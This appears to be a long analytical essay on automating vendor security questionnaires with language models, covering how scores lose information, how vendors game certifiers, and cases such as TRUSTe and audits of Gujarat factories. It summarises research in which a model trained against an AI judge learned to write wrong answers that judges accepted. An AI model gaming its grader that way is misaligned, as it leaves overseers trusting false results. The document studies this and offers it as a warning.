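Language models are inexpensive enough to use on everything a vendor submits. At list prices, the most expensive of the three main models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study cost about $20 for roughly 5,000 verdicts, or 0.4 cents each. Grading the 320 answers of an AI-CAIQ at that rate would cost about $1.30. Long answers and attachments would cost more, but still very little compared with the 40 hours of staff time that most companies in ProcessUnity's survey spend on an assessment. A model can go through every test the accountants ran for a SOC 2 Type 2 report and list the ones where a control failed, even when an analyst in a hurry may read only the summary.

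A model can also compare documents to find contradictions. For example, a vendor might say that all its laptops run detection software when, according to page 70 of its audit report, 6 of the 40 laptops the accountants sampled did not. Many tools are advertised as catching such contradictions, but there are far fewer published measurements of how often they succeed.

The closest measured example comes from finance. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a program that checks claims in AI-written memos about 30 companies against source records. Human reviewers examined 200 of its decisions and confirmed 188, or 94%. The paper is an unfinished draft with some other results left blank, so the figure is provisional. Most of the disagreements concerned the period a figure covered, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but inconclusive. Vendors'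 documents would cause the same difficulties. For example, if a vendor says it has a control that it introduced in March, the control's absence from last year's audit report doesn't contradict that answer.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes similar results from a test in which a language model decided whether reported software flaws matched the evidence for known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security judged 50 of the reports without seeing the model's decisions. The model agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. The researchers also checked every match the model had accepted in the whole study and found only one that was false. For a buyer, wrongly rejecting an answer is better than wrongly accepting one, because the buyer then asks another question instead of ending the inquiry.

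In both studies, the program had a reliable record to compare each claim with. A questionnaire without attachments provides no such record, so buyers will get more from automated checking if they ask for documents as well as answers.

A single scorer can also rate vendors more consistently than a team of people. The legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* often disagreed. On a five-point scale, one expert's ratings were about 0.9 points too low on average and another's were 0.6 points too high. One excerpt about a credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A vendor's grade could therefore depend heavily on which expert read its file. If a model rates every vendor half a point too high, a buyer can still compare them, although two buyers who use different models may reach different conclusions.

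Models also make it easy to follow up on every vague answer with a request for a particular record, such as the log of the last checksum comparison. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve a long dialogue between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, but *AIReg-Bench* tests only a single reading of a fixed document. It therefore doesn't test follow-up questions, which may be one of the most useful things a scorer can contribute.

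More questions produce more material to check. *Beyond Automation* (2026) measured this trade-off among people who test systems for security flaws. Those with access to language models produced 173% more findings that experts accepted, and the models cost about 5% as much as the testers' pay. But the experts had to review 411 candidate findings from that group, compared with 139 from the group without AI, and the supporting evidence was spread across 2,250 files. The paper recommends that tools link each finding to the actions and evidence behind it. Similarly, if a scorer cited the page and sentence behind each mark, a bank's analyst could check a doubtful mark in a minute or two.

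## What is left when both the answers and the scores are automated?

If a scorer reads only a vendor's answers, its score can't give the buyer more information about the vendor than the answers contain. In practice it often gives less, because vendors can resubmit until they pass and can tailor their answers to the scorer. The buyer can overcome this limit by giving the scorer other evidence or having it ask new questions. No published study has followed vendors and buyers who both use language models, so these conclusions are based on a theorem, economic models and experiments on other tasks.

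### The limit on a score that uses only the answers

A vendor's answers depend on its controls, and the score depends on the answers:

V → A → S

Here V is the vendor's type (sound or weak), A is its answers and S is the score. The chain means that the vendor's type affects the score only through the answers, so two vendors that submit identical answers have the same chance of each score. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

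I(V; S) ≤ I(V; A)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Xie's lecture notes on information theory state the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

In the checksum example, half the vendors are sound, so the buyer starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. If 90% of sound vendors and 30% of weak ones say yes, the answer removes 0.30 bits. A scorer that reads every answer correctly preserves all of this information. A scorer that misreads one answer in ten passes 82% of sound vendors and 34% of weak ones, so its score removes only 0.18 bits, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3 to 2.4.

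Likelihood ratios have a similar limit. The ratio for a pass is a weighted average of the ratios for all the sets of answers that pass, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. If even the most reassuring set of answers is only twice as common among sound vendors as among unsound ones, a pass can be at most twice as common among sound vendors, whatever the scoring rule.

The same limit applies to an answering tool that drafts only from stored documents. If an employee knows that the checksum comparisons stopped last year and corrects the draft, the correction adds information that the tool did not have.

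The theorem assumes a reader with unlimited time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) counts only the information a particular reader can use, and by that measure processing can create information. For example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but most people can't use it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, an analyst with an hour may learn more from a good summary than from 320 raw answers, although the summary can't reveal more than a reader with unlimited time could find in those answers.

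More evidence raises the limit. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the relevant result, that a second source of data never reduces the information available:

I(V; A, E) ≥ I(V; A)

The extra evidence E could be a checksum log, an outside scan, a news report about the vendor's last breach or the vendor's reply to a new question. A model's general knowledge of security helps the scorer interpret the answers, but it does not count as extra evidence because it is the same for every vendor.

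*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly a scorer can do when it judges only how an answer looks. Zhou trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers accepted by a judge model that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Correct answers were about 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones before training, but only 1.07 times as likely afterwards.

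Telling the judge to recompute the answer helped little, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2% of them. Zhou deliberately kept the first model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning, which created many opportunities for convincing mistakes. The pass rate can exceed the true share of correct answers by at most the share of wrong answers, so the possible overstatement is smaller in a market with few weak vendors.

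The judge could work out its own answer because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. A scorer cannot determine by reasoning alone whether an engineer compared the checksums last spring. A buyer could get a similar benefit by having the scorer find the date of the last comparison in the log before it reads what the vendor wrote.

A buyer without records could compare separate accounts of the same control. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a language model whether two responses drew on the same source, rather than which was better. By the data-processing inequality, distorting one response cannot increase the information it shares with the other. When the researchers altered responses to fool the evaluator, this method distinguished faithful from problematic ones with a score of 0.70–0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Models that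 judged quality directly scored 0.54–0.67.

A bank could therefore put the same question to a vendor's security manager and to one of its engineers. But Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee fails if people can add matching material unrelated to the truth. Two employees who use the same answering tool would add such material.

### How repeated attempts weaken a pass

Suppose a sound vendor has an 80% chance of passing an automated assessment and a weak one has a 30% chance. Vendors can try again after failing, and buyers see only that a vendor has passed. If attempts are independent, a vendor's chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is its chance on a single attempt.

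| Attempts allowed | Sound vendors that pass | Weak vendors that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance a vendor is sound after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 51% |

Valid-AI-ted's launch rules let even non-members resubmit up to ten times, so ten attempts is a realistic case. The scorer is equally accurate in every row of the table, but the buyer learns less because it never sees the failed attempts, which contain most of the information about weak vendors.

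Real attempts are not independent. If a scorer always gives the same text the same grade, resubmitting that text does not change the result. Likewise, if 30% of weak vendors always pass and the rest never do, the ratio stays at 2.7 however often they try. Retrying is a problem to the extent that scores vary by chance or vendors learn between attempts.

Private feedback helps weak vendors learn. Suppose it raises a weak vendor's chance of passing from 30% on the first attempt to 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About 90% of weak vendors would then pass within three attempts. If the chance stayed at 30% without feedback, it would take six or seven attempts for as many to pass.

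A vendor can also practise before submitting. Zhou tested this without any further training, by having a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and a judge pick the one it rated best. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A vendor could likewise draft an answer 16 times, grade the drafts with a similar model and submit the winner, and the certifier would record only one attempt.

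If the certifier publishes the number of official attempts, buyers recover the information lost through repeated attempts. In the example, a vendor that passes on the first attempt has a 73% chance of being sound. The chance falls to 43% for a pass on the second attempt and 18% on the third, because sound vendors rarely need that many. Vendors would then have more reason to practise privately, so the published count would become less useful over time.

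Hiding the rubric makes private practice harder because vendors have to guess what earns a high score. But it also leaves vendors with good controls unsure how to describe them, and buyers unsure what a grade means. Zhou's results suggest that keeping the scoring model secret would not protect it for long. One model learned to write wrong answers that its own judge accepted. Models from other companies also accepted such answers, and a panel of three still accepted more than half of them when all three had to agree. Changing some of the questions on each attempt may work better, provided the new ones require a fact or a record.

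Feedback can also make vendors safer. Suppose that 30 of the 50 weak vendors respond to a failure by adding the missing control, and the other 20 only rewrite their answers. After ten attempts, nearly all 100 vendors pass. A pass still has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between vendors. But 80% of the vendors that pass are now sound.

A vendor that fails an assessment may fix its controls or only reword its answers, depending partly on the feedback it gets. If the feedback is "explain who investigates a mismatch", the vendor can satisfy it by adding a sentence. If the feedback is "attach the last comparison", a vendor that has never made one has a reason to start. A certifier could find out whether vendors more often fix their controls or their answers by inspecting a few that failed and later passed.

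### How much weight a buyer should give the score

Vendors work harder to raise a score when more depends on it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, observers learn more from people's behaviour about gaming ability and less about natural action. Adding observers raises the stakes, so it can leave the existing ones worse informed. If more buyers start to rely on a public badge, vendors have more reason to work on it, and the buyers who already used it may learn less from it.

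In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same economists ask how much weight a decision-maker should give such a score. Applied to vendors, their model is:

score = natural score + *m* × weight × gaming ability

The weight is how far the buyer's estimate moves for each extra point, and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate. In the paper's numerical example, *m* is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. The last column below shows the average squared error, which is then (1 − weight)² + weight⁴.

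| Weight on the score | How the buyer chooses it | Share of variation in scores due to natural scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assumes nobody games it | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates the weight until it fits the data | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 74% | 0.29 |

A buyer who trusts the score completely does no better than one who ignores it. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting to the gaming, which leads the buyer to give the score a weight of 0.68. Lowering the weight further, to 0.59, reduces the error by another 9%. This works because a small cut from 0.68 immediately reduces gaming but makes almost no difference to how well the buyer uses the data. The buyer has to stick to the lower weight even though, once vendors have responded to it, the data would justify 0.74 and the buyer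 will always be tempted to trust the score more.

One bank among hundreds can't get this benefit on its own, because vendors respond to how the whole market uses the score. If only one bank discounts the score, its estimates get worse. Frankel and Kartik therefore see their result as advice for a decision-maker with market power, or as a case for government intervention. In vendor assurance, a large registry or a financial regulator could play that role.

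They also recommend most heavily discounting the data that is easiest to manipulate. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a borrower who spreads spending over several credit cards, which improves a credit score without making default any less likely. The length of a credit history may be harder to change, so it should get relatively more weight. For a vendor, the equivalent would be to give a well-written description less weight than a year of dated records.

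As in Cowgill and colleagues' model, the buyer loses information here because some vendors gain more than others. Vendors whose compliance software includes the Cloud Security Alliance's scoring rubric would have this advantage. Even an equal boost makes vendors harder to tell apart on a scale with a maximum, because their scores bunch at the top.

By contrast, evidence from Brazil suggests that raising a test's stakes can make its scores more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or for admission to the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when admission was at stake, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. Yet these scores predicted students' results at university better than the low-stakes scores did.

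This fits Frankel and Kartik's theory if the ability to prepare for a test is useful in itself. In their example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker cares about, the advice reverses and the decision-maker should give the score extra weight. A vendor that could assemble a flawless questionnaire by hand was probably well organised, which is some evidence of good security. A subscription to an answering tool is much weaker evidence, so the Brazilian result may not apply to automated answers.

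### Setting a pass mark when vendors can fake the result

Most certifiers turn a score into a pass or a fail. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test when a candidate can secretly falsify its inputs, as car makers did with devices that lowered emissions only during testing. The best test sets a higher standard than the buyer needs.

Suppose vendors' true security levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the bank needs at least 50. A pass is worth $80,000 to any vendor, and each point of exaggeration costs $4,000. With a pass mark of 50, vendors between 30 and 50 would exaggerate enough to pass. With a mark of 70, a vendor below 50 would have to spend more than $80,000 to pass, so it would not try. Vendors between 50 and 70 would exaggerate up to the mark, so the vendors that pass would be exactly those the bank wants. Perez-Richet and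 Skreta call this productive falsification, since it helps the buyer. The drawback is that a sound vendor at 55 fails if it tells the truth.

Suppose that language models reduce the cost to $800 a point. Almost any vendor can then afford to reach any mark, so a simple pass mark no longer separates them. The best test sets the mark at 100 but gives vendors below it a chance of passing without exaggerating. A vendor at 40 would have to spend $48,000 to reach 100, leaving a gain of $32,000. A 40% chance of passing is also worth $32,000, so the vendor has no reason to exaggerate. Sound vendors all exaggerate to 100 and pass, while weak ones pass 25% of the time on average. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 1 if every vendor exaggerated to a mark of 50.

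A certifier is unlikely to openly pass 40% of the vendors it knows fall short, but the example shows what it would take to deter false answers once faking becomes easy. If faking becomes easier still, the best test must also reject some sound vendors at random. If faking takes no effort at all, the paper finds that the buyer can get useful information only with a way to detect it. Written answers about controls are now almost that easy to fake. Equal access to AI tools would not help, because the paper's model already assumes that everyone knows how hard faking is.

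### Why questions multiply and answers converge

Each question a buyer added used to take the vendor's staff time to answer and the buyer's staff time to read, and overlong questionnaires led to complaints and delays. Now one model can draft an answer almost instantly and another can grade it for a fraction of a cent, so buyers have little reason to leave a question out.

Questionnaires were already growing. In SecurityScorecard's *The Questionnaire Trap* (2026), a guide based partly on interviews with practitioners, Morgan Strobel of the consultancy Crowe says companies started with the SIG, added five questions when new regulations arrived and ten more when AI did, and never removed any. Lee also describes questions that stayed in use long after their assumptions became outdated. SecurityScorecard mentions vendors that receive 37 or more requests a month.

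None of these accounts compares the length of questionnaires before and after answering tools appeared, so the claim that questionnaires will grow faster is a prediction. AI could also shorten them. SecurityScorecard's *Cybersecurity Questionnaire in the Age of AI* predicts that tools will choose questions according to a vendor's role and the data it will handle. That would save analysts' time, but a buyer that can send and grade questions without any work has less reason to tailor them.

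Vendors' answers will probably become more alike. Their tools run on similar models and draw on policies written for the same standards, and feedback from scorers pushes the wording in the same direction. Experienced people have long shaped answers in a similar way by hand. ramimac.me's *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (2024), a security practitioner's guide for vendors, insists on good faith but recommends answering the letter of a question and finding a way to say yes. For example, if a buyer asks whether the vendor has deadlines for fixing serious flaws, the vendor needn't volunteer what they are. An answering tool could apply that advice to every question.

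As vendors' answers converge, they become as uninformative as the old claims of full compliance. After ten attempts in the earlier example, 98.6% of vendors have passed, so a pass can raise the buyer's estimate by at most about 1.4%. Buyers may add harder questions, which would distinguish vendors at first, but if a written answer is enough, the tools will soon be able to answer those too.

### Whether the exchange is empty

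Some practitioners think little of value remains. The ramimac.me guide jokes that the only progress in five years is that language models now write the questionnaires, answer them and assess the responses. It also paraphrases another practitioner's view that questionnaires are a "low-signal bureaucratic chore". Lee says buyers often treat a vendor as secure simply because it returned the form.

The exchange would carry no information only if weak vendors answered as well as sound ones and nobody compared the answers with anything else. The first condition is plausible for general questions about common controls, but not for the whole questionnaire. Some vendors still admit serious gaps, and such an admission is informative whether a person or a model drafted it. If the critics are right that questionnaires were nearly worthless before AI, then AI can't have made them much less informative.

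Others expect automation to improve assurance by covering more vendors. SecurityScorecard reports that 78% of organisations have security programmes that cover less than half of their vendors. The company, which sells AI-assisted assessment tools, says in its guide that such assessment cuts manual effort by 70–80%, but gives no source for the figure. Kassi Wilson, also of Crowe, says AI may give better answers than people in some respects because it draws on the vendor's actual policies. Wilson would still check the answers against evidence.

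The case for wider coverage depends on how many weak vendors the automated assessment catches. Suppose a buyer has 100 vendors, half of them weak, and assesses 36, the average share in ProcessUnity's survey. If a careful assessment fails 70% of weak vendors, it catches about 13. An automated assessment of all 100 would have to fail at least a quarter of the weak vendors to catch as many. If vendors can make ten attempts, as in the earlier example, the automated assessment catches one or two. The threshold is higher in practice because buyers assess their most critical vendors first, and missing a weak vendor among those would do the most damage.

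SecurityScorecard's own advice partly answers this objection. In its guide, the company warns that a tool can confidently report a control that doesn't exist, and tells buyers to check answers more carefully when they suspect that AI wrote them. It recommends collecting audit reports, policies and certificates before sending any questions, then asking only about what those documents don't cover. The scorer then has more to work with than the vendor's answers, but the vendor still writes the policies and pays for most of the reports and certificates.

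## When do paid certifiers and raters tell the truth?

Paid certifiers and raters tend to be accurate when their income does not depend on the verdict and someone checks their work. Without those safeguards, auditors in India passed factories that broke pollution limits, and an American certifier gave its seal to websites that were worse than average. Researchers could show this because they had independent records of how the factories and websites behaved. Buyers of software rarely have such records, so applying these results to vendors is an inference.

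### Seals that attracted the worse websites

In the early 2000s, websites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier whose members included Microsoft and eBay. A site paid up to $7,999 a year, described its own privacy practices and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether the seal was informative, using about half a million of the most popular websites as ranked by a large American internet provider.

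Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed every download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in the paper.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
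|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. The seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was therefore 0.45, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less when they saw it. Most certified sites were still safe, since only 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests. That figure covers only members popular enough to make the provider's list. Across all 1,554 members in January 2006, 3.4% failed.

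Lax checking can make a seal worse than useless because dubious sites often gain more from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known shop would gain $3,000 from it, since customers already trust the shop, but a dubious shop would gain $20,000. If the certifier takes applicants at their word, only the dubious shop applies. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme tends to attract worse applicants when quality is hidden. If the certifier instead rejects 80% of dubious applicants and keeps their fees, the dubious shop's expected gain falls to $4,000, which is less than the fee, so it no longer applies.

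Edelman suggests that some visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless and judge it by the sites that had it in the past. Respectable founding members can then give a certifier a good name that dubious sites later exploit. TRUSTe's membership fits this pattern. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but the untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no records of how sites behaved in earlier years, so these figures depend on the assumption that their conduct did not change.

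BBBOnline, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, charged similar fees but investigated applicants more thoroughly. For example, a site had to belong to its local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The sites it certified appear more trustworthy than average, but only three were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

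TRUSTe had little financial reason to be as strict, because it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for turning one away. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly.

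TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor measured something different. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors probably expected the seal to protect them from spam and spyware too.

Harsh testing would explain the gap only if it affected certified sites more than others. This could happen if certified sites were more complex and gave the programs more to flag. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was about a third weaker but still statistically significant.

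TRUSTe also responded to Edelman's criticism of four named sites. It said that two had left the programme, a third had appeared on the member list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites, Maxmoolah, had been a member for at least 13 months. A test address given to Maxmoolah received 485 emails a week.

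If TRUSTe did make every successful applicant improve something, the seal may have raised standards without helping visitors choose between sites. To do both, a certifier must also reject applicants whose sites are still bad after the changes.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

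The low price suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but the three visits, air and water samples, and laboratory tests it involves would cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

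- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

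The colleges also took readings at some plants that still used the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention, because 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

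The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison. The last three rows are rough calculations from the paper's figures and assume that auditors never failed a reading that met the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
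| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that a passed reading was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

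Plants responded to more truthful audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The effect was clearer for water than for air, and was partly due to extreme readings at a few plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An accurate audit gives a company much less reason to improve if nobody acts on the result. The same would be true for a vendor whose customers sign contracts whatever is in its audit report.

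Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that incentive pay had an effect. But the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

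Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win business despite the back-checks. A higher fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Copying a single safeguard may therefore achieve little. False reporting was common in Gujarat even though plants already had to change auditors after three years.

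### Why competition between raters can help or hurt

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, but investors used to pay instead. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that between those years, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

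The switch made ratings more favourable but not necessarily less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

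Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans. The staff who monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency had better information than its published ratings conveyed.

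A certificate can be uninformative even when the certifier is honest. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing very little.

Suppose vendors' services are worth anywhere from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, spread evenly, and cost nothing to provide. Buyers assume that uncertified services are worthless. If the certifier publishes each vendor's exact value, its most profitable fee is $50,000. Only the better half of vendors will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of $25,000 per vendor in the market.

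Now suppose the certifier gives every vendor that pays the same certificate. A buyer then values a certified vendor at the average, $50,000. Even the worst vendor will pay a fee just below $50,000, because it would earn nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns almost twice as much by revealing nothing.

If some vendors would do buyers more harm than good, the certifier gains by excluding them, because the remaining certificates become more valuable. It therefore sets a minimal standard and doesn't reveal how far a vendor exceeds it. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's low standards fit this kind of prediction.

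Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offers exact scores for a small fee, the best vendors switch to it first and others follow, like the vendors in the earlier example that had reason to publish their test scores.

However, credit ratings got worse when competition increased. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch expanded, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default.

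The two results are compatible because they assume different things about what buyers know. In Lizzeri's model, buyers know how much each certifier reveals and can trust it to follow its own rules, so they value a more precise certificate more. Investors cannot easily tell when a rating agency has relaxed its standards, so the agency can attract issuers by being lenient. Security badges could have the same problem if buyers treat two badges as equivalent, because a vendor that fails the stricter assessment can get the other badge.

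### A certificate whose holders make fewer insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, is a more encouraging example. It covers five basic types of control, including software updates and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

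*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations obtained 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026. The government adds these to get 61,430, but CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) points out that this total counts Plus holders twice, because they must first get the basic certificate.

The scheme's supporters often cite insurance data. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), produced for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* gives the latest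 figure, 92%, and attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate.

If the 92% figure is right, uncertified organisations are 12.5 times as likely to make a claim. The strongest single answer in Marsh McLennan's data, on secure settings, had a signal strength of only 5.58. It would be surprising if a certificate that rests mainly on self-assessment were more than twice as informative. The government also does not give the number of policies or claims behind its figures, so the increase from 60% to 92% does not show that the scheme became more effective.

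The figure cannot prove that Cyber Essentials improves security, because organisations that seek a certificate may already be more inclined towards good security, as DSIT's evaluation acknowledges. Most of them said they would probably have introduced the controls anyway. But when the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, announced the figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* in 2024, she said the government could now "prove" this.

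The evaluation also reports that 66% of businesses that use Cyber Essentials have a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 18% of other businesses. Answers to a more general question barely differed, with 96% of scheme users and 94% of organisations that had never held a certificate agreeing that they take cyber security seriously.

As with Marsh McLennan's correlations, self-selection is not much of a problem for a buyer, who only needs to know whether certified organisations are safer. It is also weaker here than in a purely voluntary scheme. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first became certified mainly because a contract required it, and 17% because a customer did. Only 16% did so mainly to improve their security. If organisations that had to get a certificate made as few claims as those that volunteered, caution among applicants would be a less likely explanation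 for the 92%. (Muncaster reports that, according to the government, no organisation sought a certificate in the past year because a customer asked, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.)

For a buyer, the bigger problem is that certified organisations may claim less often even when they have as many incidents. CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover* describes free cover of up to £25,000 for organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation and opt in. Almost nobody in DSIT's survey sought a certificate mainly for the insurance, so some holders may forget they have it. An organisation that bought its own policy is more likely to remember it, and may have bought it because it expected to need it.

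Incident reports could settle the question, but the government holds no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident in the previous year, according to *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

Some biases would make the certificate look less informative than it is. The government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same medium and large organisations repeatedly, found that those hit by a damaging incident were more likely to improve on all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. Gandal and colleagues found that Israeli firms also tended to add controls after an attack. If such organisations then get certified, the certified group will include more organisations that are frequently targeted.

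DSIT's evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the five Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were dealt with when the controls were missing. A certificate is therefore probably a sign of better security, although the 92% may well overstate the difference.

ISO 27001 is broader than Cyber Essentials, but having it does not guarantee that an organisation meets all the basic controls in Cyber Essentials. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that buyers who care about these controls should ask for evidence of them even from vendors with ISO 27001.

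A buyer can infer much less from the absence of a Cyber Essentials certificate, at least for small vendors, because most small companies, including sound ones, don't get one. CyberSmart's statistics suggest that about 52% of large British employers obtained one in the year to June 2026, but only 1.4% of the smallest.

### What automation does to each safeguard

These cases suggest six conditions that help keep a certificate informative. The studies did not test language models, so the last column of the table is an inference.

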